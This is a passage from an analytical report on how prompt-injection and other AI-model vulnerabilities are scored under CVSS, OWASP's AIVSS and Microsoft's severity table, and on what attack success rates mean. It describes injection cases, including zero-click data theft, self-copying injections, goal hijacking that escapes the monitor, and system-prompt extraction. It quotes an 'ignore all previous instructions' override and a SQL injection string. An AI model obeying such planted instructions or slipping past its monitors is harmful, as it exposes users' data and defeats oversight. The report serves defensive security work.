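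The reviewers could also create variation. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, the reviewers asked for distinct evaluations, and the model changed three of the ratings by one point each. One attack that leaks personal information appears in the study twice, under extraction and under inference. Its CVSS vector is the same both times, but its OWASP Risk Rating is High in one place and Critical in the other.

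Before the main study, Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine CVE records that already had official ratings. The models matched the whole CVSS vector for seven records but all the SSVC values for only one. The CVSS result is less reassuring than it looks, because the models may have seen the official vectors in training (the CVE numbers date from 2014 to 2019) and none of the nine flaws involved a language model.

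Four of the 56 published CVSS scores also don't match their vectors. For example, two black-box jailbreaks have a published score of 7.2, but their vector gives 5.8. Human scorers make this mistake too, as Moia and colleagues did when they rated token wasting.

More fundamentally, scores can vary widely without being accurate, since even scores assigned at random would have high entropy. The study doesn't compare the CVSS ranking with an independent one, such as a ranking by the losses the attacks caused or by experts who hadn't seen the scores, so it doesn't show that CVSS ranks these attacks badly.

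A metric that barely varies among AI attacks can still be useful. Attack Vector is Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, so it doesn't help an analyst decide which prompt injection to fix first. But a security team usually has AI flaws and ordinary flaws in the same queue, and the metric still separates a prompt injection from a flaw that requires physical access to the hardware. The study is better evidence against scoring attack techniques in the abstract than against CVSS.

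### OWASP's formula for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) addresses the complaint that CVSS scores don't reflect what an agent can do. Its premise is that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. OWASP gives the example of a SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

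An earlier draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, used the numerical weights of CVSS 3 and multiplied together nine AI factors, including robustness, data sensitivity and ethical implications. Each factor was scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst. Multiplication suits such factors badly because nine middling scores of 0.5 give a product of about 0.002, and a single zero makes the product zero, however high the other eight are.

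Version 0.8 works quite differently. The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates this version to 19 March 2026.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
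| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services or databases |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Fixed behaviour | Highly variable behaviour with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
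| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The value 0.5 covers the cases in between. An agent scores 0.5 for autonomy if it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work, and 0.5 for tools if it can change data only through a short list of permitted tools.

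The analyst then makes two calculations:

1. Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier.
2. AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working method, and 0.5 if nobody has. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Analysts use a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1 unless they have evidence for other values.

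In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant then gives inaccurate results without alerting the software that monitors it. The attack's CVSS 4.0 base score is 2.1. Of the ten AI-specific factors, language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each rate 1, autonomy rates 0.5, and the other three rate 0, for a total of 6.5.

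- Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

A Low flaw has become a High one, although the assistant uses no tools and the damage is limited to wrong answers.

Two of the inputs are questionable. OWASP rates self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goal, but under OWASP's rubric an agent that can change only its prompts or settings rates 0.5. With that value, the score is 6.7 (Medium). OWASP also sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but that metric covers people other than the attacker. Correcting this mistake would raise the base score. Llama made the same mistake in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study until a reviewer corrected it.

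### What supports the weights

OWASP gives the ten factors equal weight and doesn't explain why. An agent's autonomy to change a city's water supply without approval therefore adds as much to its score as taking instructions in ordinary language adds to a chatbot's. OWASP is more open about the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67. It calls the figure a "provisional anchor" that the project's designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their defences work.

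The closest thing to outside evidence is a survey from December 2025, in which contributors to the project ranked the same ten risks.

| Risk in the worked example | CVSS 4.0 | Sum of factors | AIVSS | Contributors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Highest |
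| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Low |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Near the top |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Near the top |

Contributors to the OWASP project ranked goal manipulation near the top in the survey, but it is at the bottom of OWASP's scores. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because the contributors ranked whole categories, while OWASP scored single scenarios and chose a mild one for goal manipulation. The survey also can't validate the formula's weights, because the respondents had worked on the project and ranked risks without comparing the ten factors. OWASP takes the narrow spread of their rankings as support for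 a weighted approach, yet its formula weights every factor the same.

The table also shows that AIVSS squeezes scores together. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of the ten are Critical. This follows from the formula. For an agent whose factors add up to 9, as in the tool misuse example, the default values give:

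AIVSS score = 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS base score

Any flaw in that agent with a base score of 2 or more would be Critical. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's main complaint about the older scales was that their scores varied too little, and AIVSS scores vary even less than the CVSS scores they start from.

OWASP argues that the uplift can change the order in which a company fixes its flaws, but in the worked examples it only breaks a tie at the top and swaps cascading failures with identity impersonation. If a company rates the ten factors once for an agent and leaves the multipliers at their defaults, the order of that agent's flaws can't change. AIVSS is more likely to change priorities between agents, by moving flaws in the most capable ones up the list.

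Some of the uplift also counts the same danger twice. In the tool misuse example, OWASP uses the agent's connection to a company's internal development tools to justify High damage to subsequent systems in the CVSS vector, then again to justify the maximum scores for tools and multi-agent interaction. CVSS 4.0 alone can therefore represent much of the extra damage in the SQL injection example, if the analyst counts the outside systems the agent can reach. It has no metric for an agent's memory or lack of logs, except where these affect how hard the attack is or what it damages.

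The ten factors may be more useful than the score they produce. OWASP advises that if most of a score comes from the uplift, the company should restrict the agent, for instance by removing tools or shortening its memory, and not just patch the flaw. A team can follow that advice without knowing the right weights. The project is also drafting an SSVC decision tree to accompany the scores. It will need finer distinctions than the tree that put 47 of 56 attacks in the Immediate group.

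### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft uses a "bug bar" to grade flaws in its own products as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. In 2019 Marshall and colleagues wrote a supplement that described nine threats to machine learning, with examples but no grades. Prompt injection wasn't among the nine. The closest was "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a system do a task its creator never intended.

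In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced three categories of AI vulnerability: manipulating a model's response to a request, manipulating the model during training, and inferring private information from its answers. Microsoft did not reclassify older kinds of attack. Copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account remained information disclosure, and altering stored weights remained tampering, both of which are STRIDE categories.

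Microsoft's 2023 version used the term "command injection" instead of "prompt injection" because Microsoft didn't consider getting text into a prompt a vulnerability unless the text substantially changed what the model did. An instruction that made the model do a completely different task counted, but irrelevant text didn't. Attacks that affected only the attacker, such as tricking a chatbot into giving him a strange answer, were out of scope.

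Microsoft has since gone back to the term "prompt injection" and now grades the attack by its result. The attack is Critical if it lets someone take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction. It is Important if the victim has to click at least once. Altered images and other adversarial inputs get the same grades for the same results.

Inference attacks depend on how sensitive the data is.

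| What the attacker learns | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing detail of a record in the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The contents of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole data set, such as the share of records from one group | Moderate | Low | Low |
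| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Model theft has its own row, graded by the sensitivity of the model, and Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating.

Microsoft's table gives sensible ratings to some attacks that Mansour Bahar and Wazan's models overrated. Six of their eight inference attacks scored 8.6, including a method for detecting whether a model's developer trained it on copyrighted books. If the books are public, the table rates this Low, which seems much closer to the harm done. An analyst using CVSS could also get a lower score, 5.3, by rating the loss of confidentiality as Low and leaving Scope unchanged. But the table specifies which question to ask about the data, while CVSS leaves more to the analyst's judgment.

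The table also makes EchoLeak quick to rate. The attack took another user's data without a click, so it counts as Critical. NIST's analysts rated it High under CVSS because they disagreed with Microsoft about Scope and Integrity, neither of which is in the table. The dispute about user interaction remains, however, because someone who counted the employee's question to Copilot as interaction would choose Important.

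Microsoft's scale is quick to apply, but it can give the same grade to a leak of one calendar entry and a leak of an entire mailbox. Microsoft takes ease of exploitation into account, but the table doesn't show how. For inference attacks, the attacker must reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", but Microsoft doesn't give a figure. When two raters disagree, an outsider can compare their CVSS vectors to see where they differ, which isn't possible with only a grade such as "Important".

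### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to a model and is usually hidden from users. The chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, would reveal its system prompt if a logged-in user told it to ignore its rules. VulnCheck published this as CVE-2026-126767 in November 2026 and scored it 4.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 5.3 under CVSS 4.0, both Medium. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability.

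In 2023 Microsoft listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability and graded it by how sensitive the prompt was. It now excludes extraction "by interacting with the service or otherwise", whatever the prompt contains.

The argument for the exclusion is that developers shouldn't rely on the secrecy of text that users can get a model to repeat. If a prompt contains a password, the mistake was putting it there. But VulnCheck warns in its description that the leaked instructions would help an attacker design further prompt injections. That risk is real, but its size depends on the instructions. A prompt that names internal tools and explains when to call them is more useful to an attacker than one that tells the assistant to be polite. Microsoft's current rule can't distinguish between these cases, although its 2023 rule could.

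CVSS can express either view. VulnCheck rated the loss of confidentiality as Low and the other damage as None. An analyst who agreed with Microsoft that the prompt was never a secret would choose None for confidentiality too, and the score would be 0.0. The disagreement is about whether anything confidential leaked, and a new formula wouldn't settle it. AIVSS would add to the confusion, because in an agent whose factors add up to 6.5, its default values would turn a base score of 5.3 into 8.3, which is High.

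A better argument for a separate scale is that CVSS 4.0 gives the same score, 5.3, to a flaw that leaks the system prompt and to one in DeepSeek-Reasonix, for which a researcher has published an exploit that runs commands through prompt injection. The US agency CISA also gave the two flaws identical SSVC values in CWE's records: a published exploit, no automation and partial technical impact. Most people would rather have their system prompt leaked than have a stranger run commands on their computer, and Microsoft's table would rate the two flaws differently.

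The tie depends a lot on who scored the flaws, though. VulDB, another vulnerability database, rated all three kinds of damage from the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw as Low. VulnCheck rated all three as High for the hijacking flaw in Vibe-Trading, which received a score of 8.7.

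## Behaviour that varies from run to run

The same hostile email may fail against an assistant on one attempt and work on the next, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, which critics consider a serious gap for AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan, who scored 56 attacks on language models, wanted CVSS to include one. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a tianpan.co blog post on paying researchers for AI flaws, argues that such flaws should be measured by "success rate, not yes/no".

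### The race-condition precedent

Ordinary exploits can be unreliable too. An attacker exploiting a race condition, for example, may miss the brief gap many times. Analysts have scored such flaws for years, though the two current versions of CVSS treat them differently.

| Metric | FIRST's wording | Value for a race condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity, version 3.1 | Low: the attacker "can expect repeatable success". High: success "depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control" | High |
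| Attack Complexity, version 4.0 | Covers the evasion of built-in defences and "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" | Low, if there is no defence to evade |
| Attack Requirements, version 4.0 | Present: success depends on "specific deployment and execution conditions" | Present |

NIST's analysts follow the version 3.1 rule. In one NVD comparison, an analyst changed the Attack Complexity of CVE-2024-36304 from Low to High with the note "Race Condition identified". But FIRST says in a footnote that High doesn't indicate how much extra effort the attacker needs, so an exploit that works half the time gets the same value as one that works once in 10,000 tries.

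In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), Attack Complexity is an awkward metric for recording randomness. Attack Complexity covers defences that the attacker must act to overcome, because otherwise "the attack will always fail". A filter that lets through 3% of identical emails doesn't meet that description. Attack Requirements fits better, since FIRST says an attacker who ignores the conditions this metric covers "may succeed only occasionally or not succeed at all".

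Whether a model's random choice of words counts as an execution condition is debatable. The attacker can't control it and may have to repeat the attack, as with a race condition. But the Attack Requirements metric is meant for conditions that hold only in some installations or at some moments, and nearly every installation of a language model has some randomness. Most scorers choose None. Of the 14 prompt injection records in CWE's entry that have full version 4.0 vectors, only three have Present.

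The choice has little effect on a version 4.0 score. In an example from Checkmarx, a security company, a race condition that lets a stranger take full control of a server scores 8.1 in version 3.1 and 9.2 in version 4.0. Without the race, the same flaw would score 9.8 and 9.3, so the race lowers the score by 1.7 points in version 3.1 and 0.1 in version 4.0. Amazon gave exactly the same values as in Checkmarx's example to the flaw in its Strands Python tool, where a crafted prompt gets around human approval. Amazon may have chosen them because of the model's variability or some particular configuration.

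OWASP's formula for AI agents instead raises the score when behaviour is highly variable. Both adjustments have a rationale, because an unreliable attack is harder to carry out and an unpredictable agent is harder to defend, but neither uses the attack's actual success rate.

### Many tries at a low success rate

A low attack success rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of indirect prompt injection by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.79%, averaged per query to the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives October figures of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, two related models. Cross took these from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card, and they are probably per query too.

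Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-6 Sol failed 2.87% of the time. With p = 0.0287, the formula gives the probability of at least one failure as 1 − 0.9713²⁵ = 0.52 after 25 tries and 1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ = 0.95 after 100.

| Model | Success per try | After 25 tries | After 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
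|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 5% | 19% | 330 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 52% | 95% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 62% | 98% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 66% | 99% | 17 |

If an attacker emails a hundred employees of one company and each employee's assistant reads the email, the attacker gets a hundred tries. This supports scoring the flaw as if the attack will work. The success rate still matters, because GPT-6 Astra would probably withstand the same hundred emails and GPT-6 Sol probably wouldn't.

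An estimate of how many attacks succeed needs a realistic number of attempts. An example on tianpan.co has an agent that makes a million tool calls a day and an injection that works 8% of the time, which it says gives 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That total would be right only if the attacker's text were present in every call.

Some injections can copy themselves, and each copy is another attempt. Cross describes how OpenAI's red team, testing in simulated environments, found text that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the text into email replies, files and Slack posts. If each copy works 2.87% of the time, the attack keeps spreading when each hijacked agent passes it to more than about 35 others on average. A low success rate may therefore contain the attack in a small office but not in a large company.

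### Why the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but a published success rate is usually an average over many different attacks and tasks. Suppose an attack always works on two of ten tasks and never works on the other eight. Its average success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after a thousand. If each try independently had a 20% chance of working, success would be almost certain after 25 tries.

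VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on a system the model operated through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded at least once. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached that level after about 8 attempts, and failure after 200 would have been practically impossible. Some of the attacks must therefore have been much more likely to succeed than others.

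Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, covers research showing that a large set of successful prompt injections may be the same attack repeated. A thousand variants of one attack are closer to one attempt than to a thousand, because a defence that stops one will probably stop most of the others.

These effects make the formula overstate the attacker's chances, but adaptation can make it understate them, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. OpenAI's jailbreak tests use attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also uses an adaptive method, taken from a study of 14 models.

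Someone attacking a stranger's email assistant may not see its answers, but can often buy the same product and test attacks on it. The attacker can fail hundreds of times in private, then send the victim the one version that works nearly every time. The average success rate across all versions is then a poor guide to whether that attack will succeed. CVSS analysts already assume that the attacker knows the target well, so Low complexity is a fair rating for an injection tested this way. A Low rating is harder to justify when the attacker can't obtain the product, or when the company's own instructions to the model change the result.

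### Success rates in other tests

Results for Anthropic's models show how much the attack success rate depends on the setting. The summary *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives Anthropic's April 2026 results for Mythos Preview and older models using a computer or a browser. The news site The Decoder covers later results for Opus 5, including a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. That test counts successes after 15 attempts.

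*FrontierBreach*, an independent comparison from November 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, tested 22 models, all at medium effort. PromptArmor planted attacks in realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based them on attacks it had found in use.

| Source | Setting | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Injection Robustness* | Computer use, extended thinking | Single attempts | Opus 4.6: 17.8%; Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
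| *Prompt Injection Robustness* | Browser, no safeguards | Test cases | Opus 4.6: 80.41%; Mythos Preview: 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| *Prompt Injection Robustness* | Browser, with safeguards | Test cases | Opus 4.6: 7.43%; Mythos Preview: 0% |
| The Decoder | Gray Swan's injection test | Success after 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
| The Decoder | Browser agent | Scenarios | Opus 5: 0% of 129 |
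| PromptArmor | Professional tasks | Test cases | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%; GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3%; Grok 4.5: 91.4% |

OpenAI and PromptArmor both found that GPT-6 Astra resists injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but their failure rates differ widely. Astra's rate is 0.21% in OpenAI's test and 7.6% in PromptArmor's, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is 3.77% and 33.3%. OpenAI also used its GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had already been trained against the kind of attacker used in the test. PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as the one that breaks frontier models most often. The rates are also hard to compare because PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which could mean two things. If a test case counts as a success when any of five tries works, 7.6% per case is about 1.6% per try, assuming independence. If PromptArmor averaged the five tries,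 the rate per try is 7.6%.

Small samples limit what anyone can conclude from the lowest rates. PromptArmor's margin of error for Gemini 4 Carbon is 2.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Larger tests tend to find successful attacks. Dziemian (2026) describes a public contest, run by Gray Swan with British and American government institutes, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. It reports success rates per attempt, and every model failed at least once.

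An analyst can't put any of these numbers in a CVSS vector. The metrics offer at most a choice between two values, while the measured rates range from a fraction of a percent to over 90%. FIRST's method for adding metrics would let a vendor publish the rate beside the score, but the figure would mean little unless the vendor also stated the setting, the safeguards and the unit.

### Reproducing a report and confirming a fix

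A security team normally repeats a reported attack before accepting it. According to a post on tianpan.co, many bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, require an exploit to work at least half the time. That rule would exclude most of the attacks in the table above. The post recommends that researchers submit the exact prompt, the model version and settings, a record of one full success, and the success rate over at least 20 attempts.

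Twenty attempts are usually enough to reproduce a common failure but not a rare one. If an injection works 8% of the time, the team has a 19% chance of never reproducing it in 20 independent tries. If it works 2.87% of the time, that chance is 56%, so the team would reject a genuine report more often than not.

It can also be unclear which model the researcher attacked. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) explains that Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 send some requests to a fallback model, and that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback. A team that repeats the attack on Fable 5.1 itself could reasonably conclude that the original report was wrong, even though a customer of the product might still be at risk.

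Confirming a fix takes many more tries than confirming the flaw. Suppose the team changes the model's instructions and the injection that worked 8% of the time now fails 20 times in a row. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the change may have done nothing. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 failures in a row, and to show that it is below 0.1%, 2,995. These tests cover only the prompts the team tried, and an attacker may adapt to the new instructions.

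A fix in ordinary code is much easier to check. Microsoft could test whether Copilot's filter caught the image format that EchoLeak used, and the filter would give the same result every time. This is a practical reason to prefer NVIDIA's approach of repairing the application. When the only fix is retraining or a better prompt, the vendor should, according to tianpan.co, say that it has lowered the success rate, not that it has removed the flaw.

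### Scores after a model update

FIRST intends CVSS base metrics to describe qualities that stay constant over time. This works for ordinary software because a CVE record lists the affected versions, and a corrected version counts as a different product for scoring. But a company that hosts a model can replace it without its customers doing anything. GCVE's entry for EchoLeak has only a dash in the field for Copilot's affected version, so the score isn't tied to a public version number.

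An update can greatly improve a model's resistance to attacks, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it can also weaken it. Zorz describes agents that became easier to hijack after training on more injection attacks, so old attacks are worth repeating after every update. Comparing published rates is less reliable than rerunning the same test. VentureBeat reports a 0% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, across 200 attempts. Digital Applied (2026) reports 2.09% for the newer Opus 4.8 in coding, against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The later test may have been harder.

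CVSS scores are more stable than attack success rates because they mostly don't depend on them. If an update cuts an injection's success rate from 80% to 1%, a successful attack still does the same damage, and the CVSS vector may not change at all. The score stays defensible until the attack stops working altogether. But a company that uses the score to decide what to fix next won't see the improvement in it, or see the rate go back up.

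### Whether anyone attacks

An attack's success rate is different from the likelihood that anyone will try it. Criminals may ignore an injection that works nine times in ten, while thousands of them try another that almost always fails. CVSS deliberately leaves the likelihood of an attack out of the base score for all software, so the omission is not a defect specific to AI.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. GCVE's entry for EchoLeak shows an estimate of 7.17% on 16 November 2026, which is low in absolute terms but higher than for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities. It doesn't mean that an attacker's email has a 7% chance of working or that a Copilot customer has that chance of losing data, since Microsoft repaired the service in 2025. The same entry includes a June 2025 assessment in which CISA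 listed no known exploitation but judged that the attack could be automated. The lack of known victims therefore doesn't contradict Microsoft's Critical score for EchoLeak.

Known incidents of prompt injection are rare. OWASP put it first in its August 2026 list of risks for language model applications, but admitted that a ranking by incidents alone would leave it out of the top ten (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). OWASP argues that companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases and "the public count understates the risk". That is plausible but hard to test, because incidents would also be rare if few people were attacking.

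There is evidence that some people are trying such attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for attacking agents this way. If such tools spread, attempts will increase, and even a success rate of 0.21% may produce victims.

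## Inputs in ordinary language

SQL injection and prompt injection both work by getting a system to treat an attacker's data as an instruction. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending code and data to the database separately, but a language model receives both as a single stream of tokens. This is a problem for STRIDE, which relies on boundaries that some component can defend, and for CVE records, which normally describe a flaw that a new version removes.

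### A database query and a prompt

Suppose a web shop looks up orders by surname and pastes whatever the visitor types straight into the query. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` changes the condition to "the surname is blank, or 1 equals 1". That is true of every order, so the shop displays them all. A parameterised query prevents this.

| Step | Parameterised SQL query | Prompt containing an email |
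|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the fixed part | `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?` | "Summarise the email below for the employee." |
| The program adds the outside text | It sends the surname separately, to fill the question mark | It pastes the email below the instruction |
| The system processes the result | The database has worked out the structure of the query before it uses the surname | The model processes the instruction and the email as one sequence of tokens |
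| The outside text is hostile | The database looks for a customer whose surname is `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody | The model may follow the email's instructions |

The database determines what the query will do before it reads the surname, so no surname can change what the query does. A model has no such earlier stage. It predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and it processes the stranger's words in the same way as the company's. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) add in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar.

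Developers can check some inputs strictly. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for prompt injection, has included the example of a chatbot that explains the difference between two CWE entries. An attacker enters "CWE-78" followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots. The program can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. An email assistant can't do the same, because an email may legitimately contain any sentence, including an instruction.

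Developers can also put markers around the email, train the model to ignore orders inside them, or screen the text with a second model. These measures make attacks less likely to work, but they aren't a boundary. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites an injection after seeing which earlier versions worked. One defence, the classifier PIGuard, had stopped every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an older model, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

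### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. In a language model there is only ever a "next token", so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

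David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers should assume that some injections will work, use ordinary code to limit what the system can do afterwards, and distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

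The premise about tokens doesn't quite prove the conclusion. A system that predicts tokens could in principle learn to ignore every instruction in an email, and the newest models do resist far more injections than older ones. But nobody can show that a model will ignore every injected instruction, whereas a developer can show this for a parameterised query. David C's claim is carefully hedged and is about current models.

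Opinion on prompt injection hadn't changed much by mid-2026. In June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*), and in July Shostack called it "currently unsolvable".

### A trust boundary that only the model could enforce

At most trust boundaries in a STRIDE diagram, a component on the trusted side can check what arrives, as a web shop's server checks what a browser sends. In the email assistant, the team can draw a boundary where the controller assembles the prompt, but the prompt then contains both the stranger's email and the company's instructions. The boundary between the two lies inside the prompt, where only the model can enforce it.

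Dependable controls therefore have to apply after the model reads the input. Shostack gives the example of a language model that processes expense claims. An employee adds a story about a grandmother who preferred approving claims that broke the rules to arguing with her staff. With no other controls, the model may approve a stay at the Ritz. A spending limit in ordinary code would catch the claim however persuasive the story was. Microsoft also advises teams to limit the damage from failures and to treat some remaining risk as normal for AI systems.

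### What a new version removes

Some CVE records for prompt injection look just like records for other software. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract a private issue, an entry in a project's tracker. The affected version ranges end before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. CIRCL's *CWE-1427* traces the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw to one function and recommends upgrading to version 2.53.0. But EchoLeak's record lists no version.

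How many prompt injections a new version blocks depends on the repair. Removing an email assistant's sending tool blocks every injection that needs the tool, just as a parameterised query blocks every SQL injection through a surname field. A better filter or a stricter system prompt blocks only some wordings, and an attacker may find another that works. A CVE record lists a fixed version in the same way for both kinds of repair, so a customer may not be able to tell which one the vendor made.

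The CWE labels on these records are also unsettled. CWE-1427 is meant for flaws in how a product builds prompts. MITRE warns that jailbreaks may need a different entry, and so may prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, which MITRE says may happen in indirect injection.

Scorers don't follow this guidance consistently. Vibe-Trading's flaw, an indirect injection, is classified under CWE-1427. DeepSeek-Reasonix's flaw is classified under both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

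EchoLeak has had two CWE labels, neither of them CWE-1427. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from August 2025, lists CWE-77 (command injection). The current record at GCVE lists the broader CWE-74, although its description still contains the phrase "Ai command injection". The record includes no reason for the change.

Both names refer to "special elements", such as the quotation mark in the SQL example, but EchoLeak's instructions were ordinary English. CWE-74 still fits the end of the attack quite well, since it concerns output that another component uses, and Copilot's answer carried a harmful image address to the browser.

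MITRE's advice on prevention is harder to defend. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective, but admits in the same entry that a model often has no way to recognise a malicious instruction. Sanitising works for a CWE number, but for an email, David C seems right to object that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

### Putting the boundary outside the model

A developer who accepts that the model will confuse instructions with data can still prevent that confusion from causing certain actions. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, once the assistant has read a stranger's email, it shouldn't be able to send mail from the employee's account, because the stranger can't.

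In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved a version of this rule with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent has no leak that the imaginary agent lacks if reading anything untrusted immediately and permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

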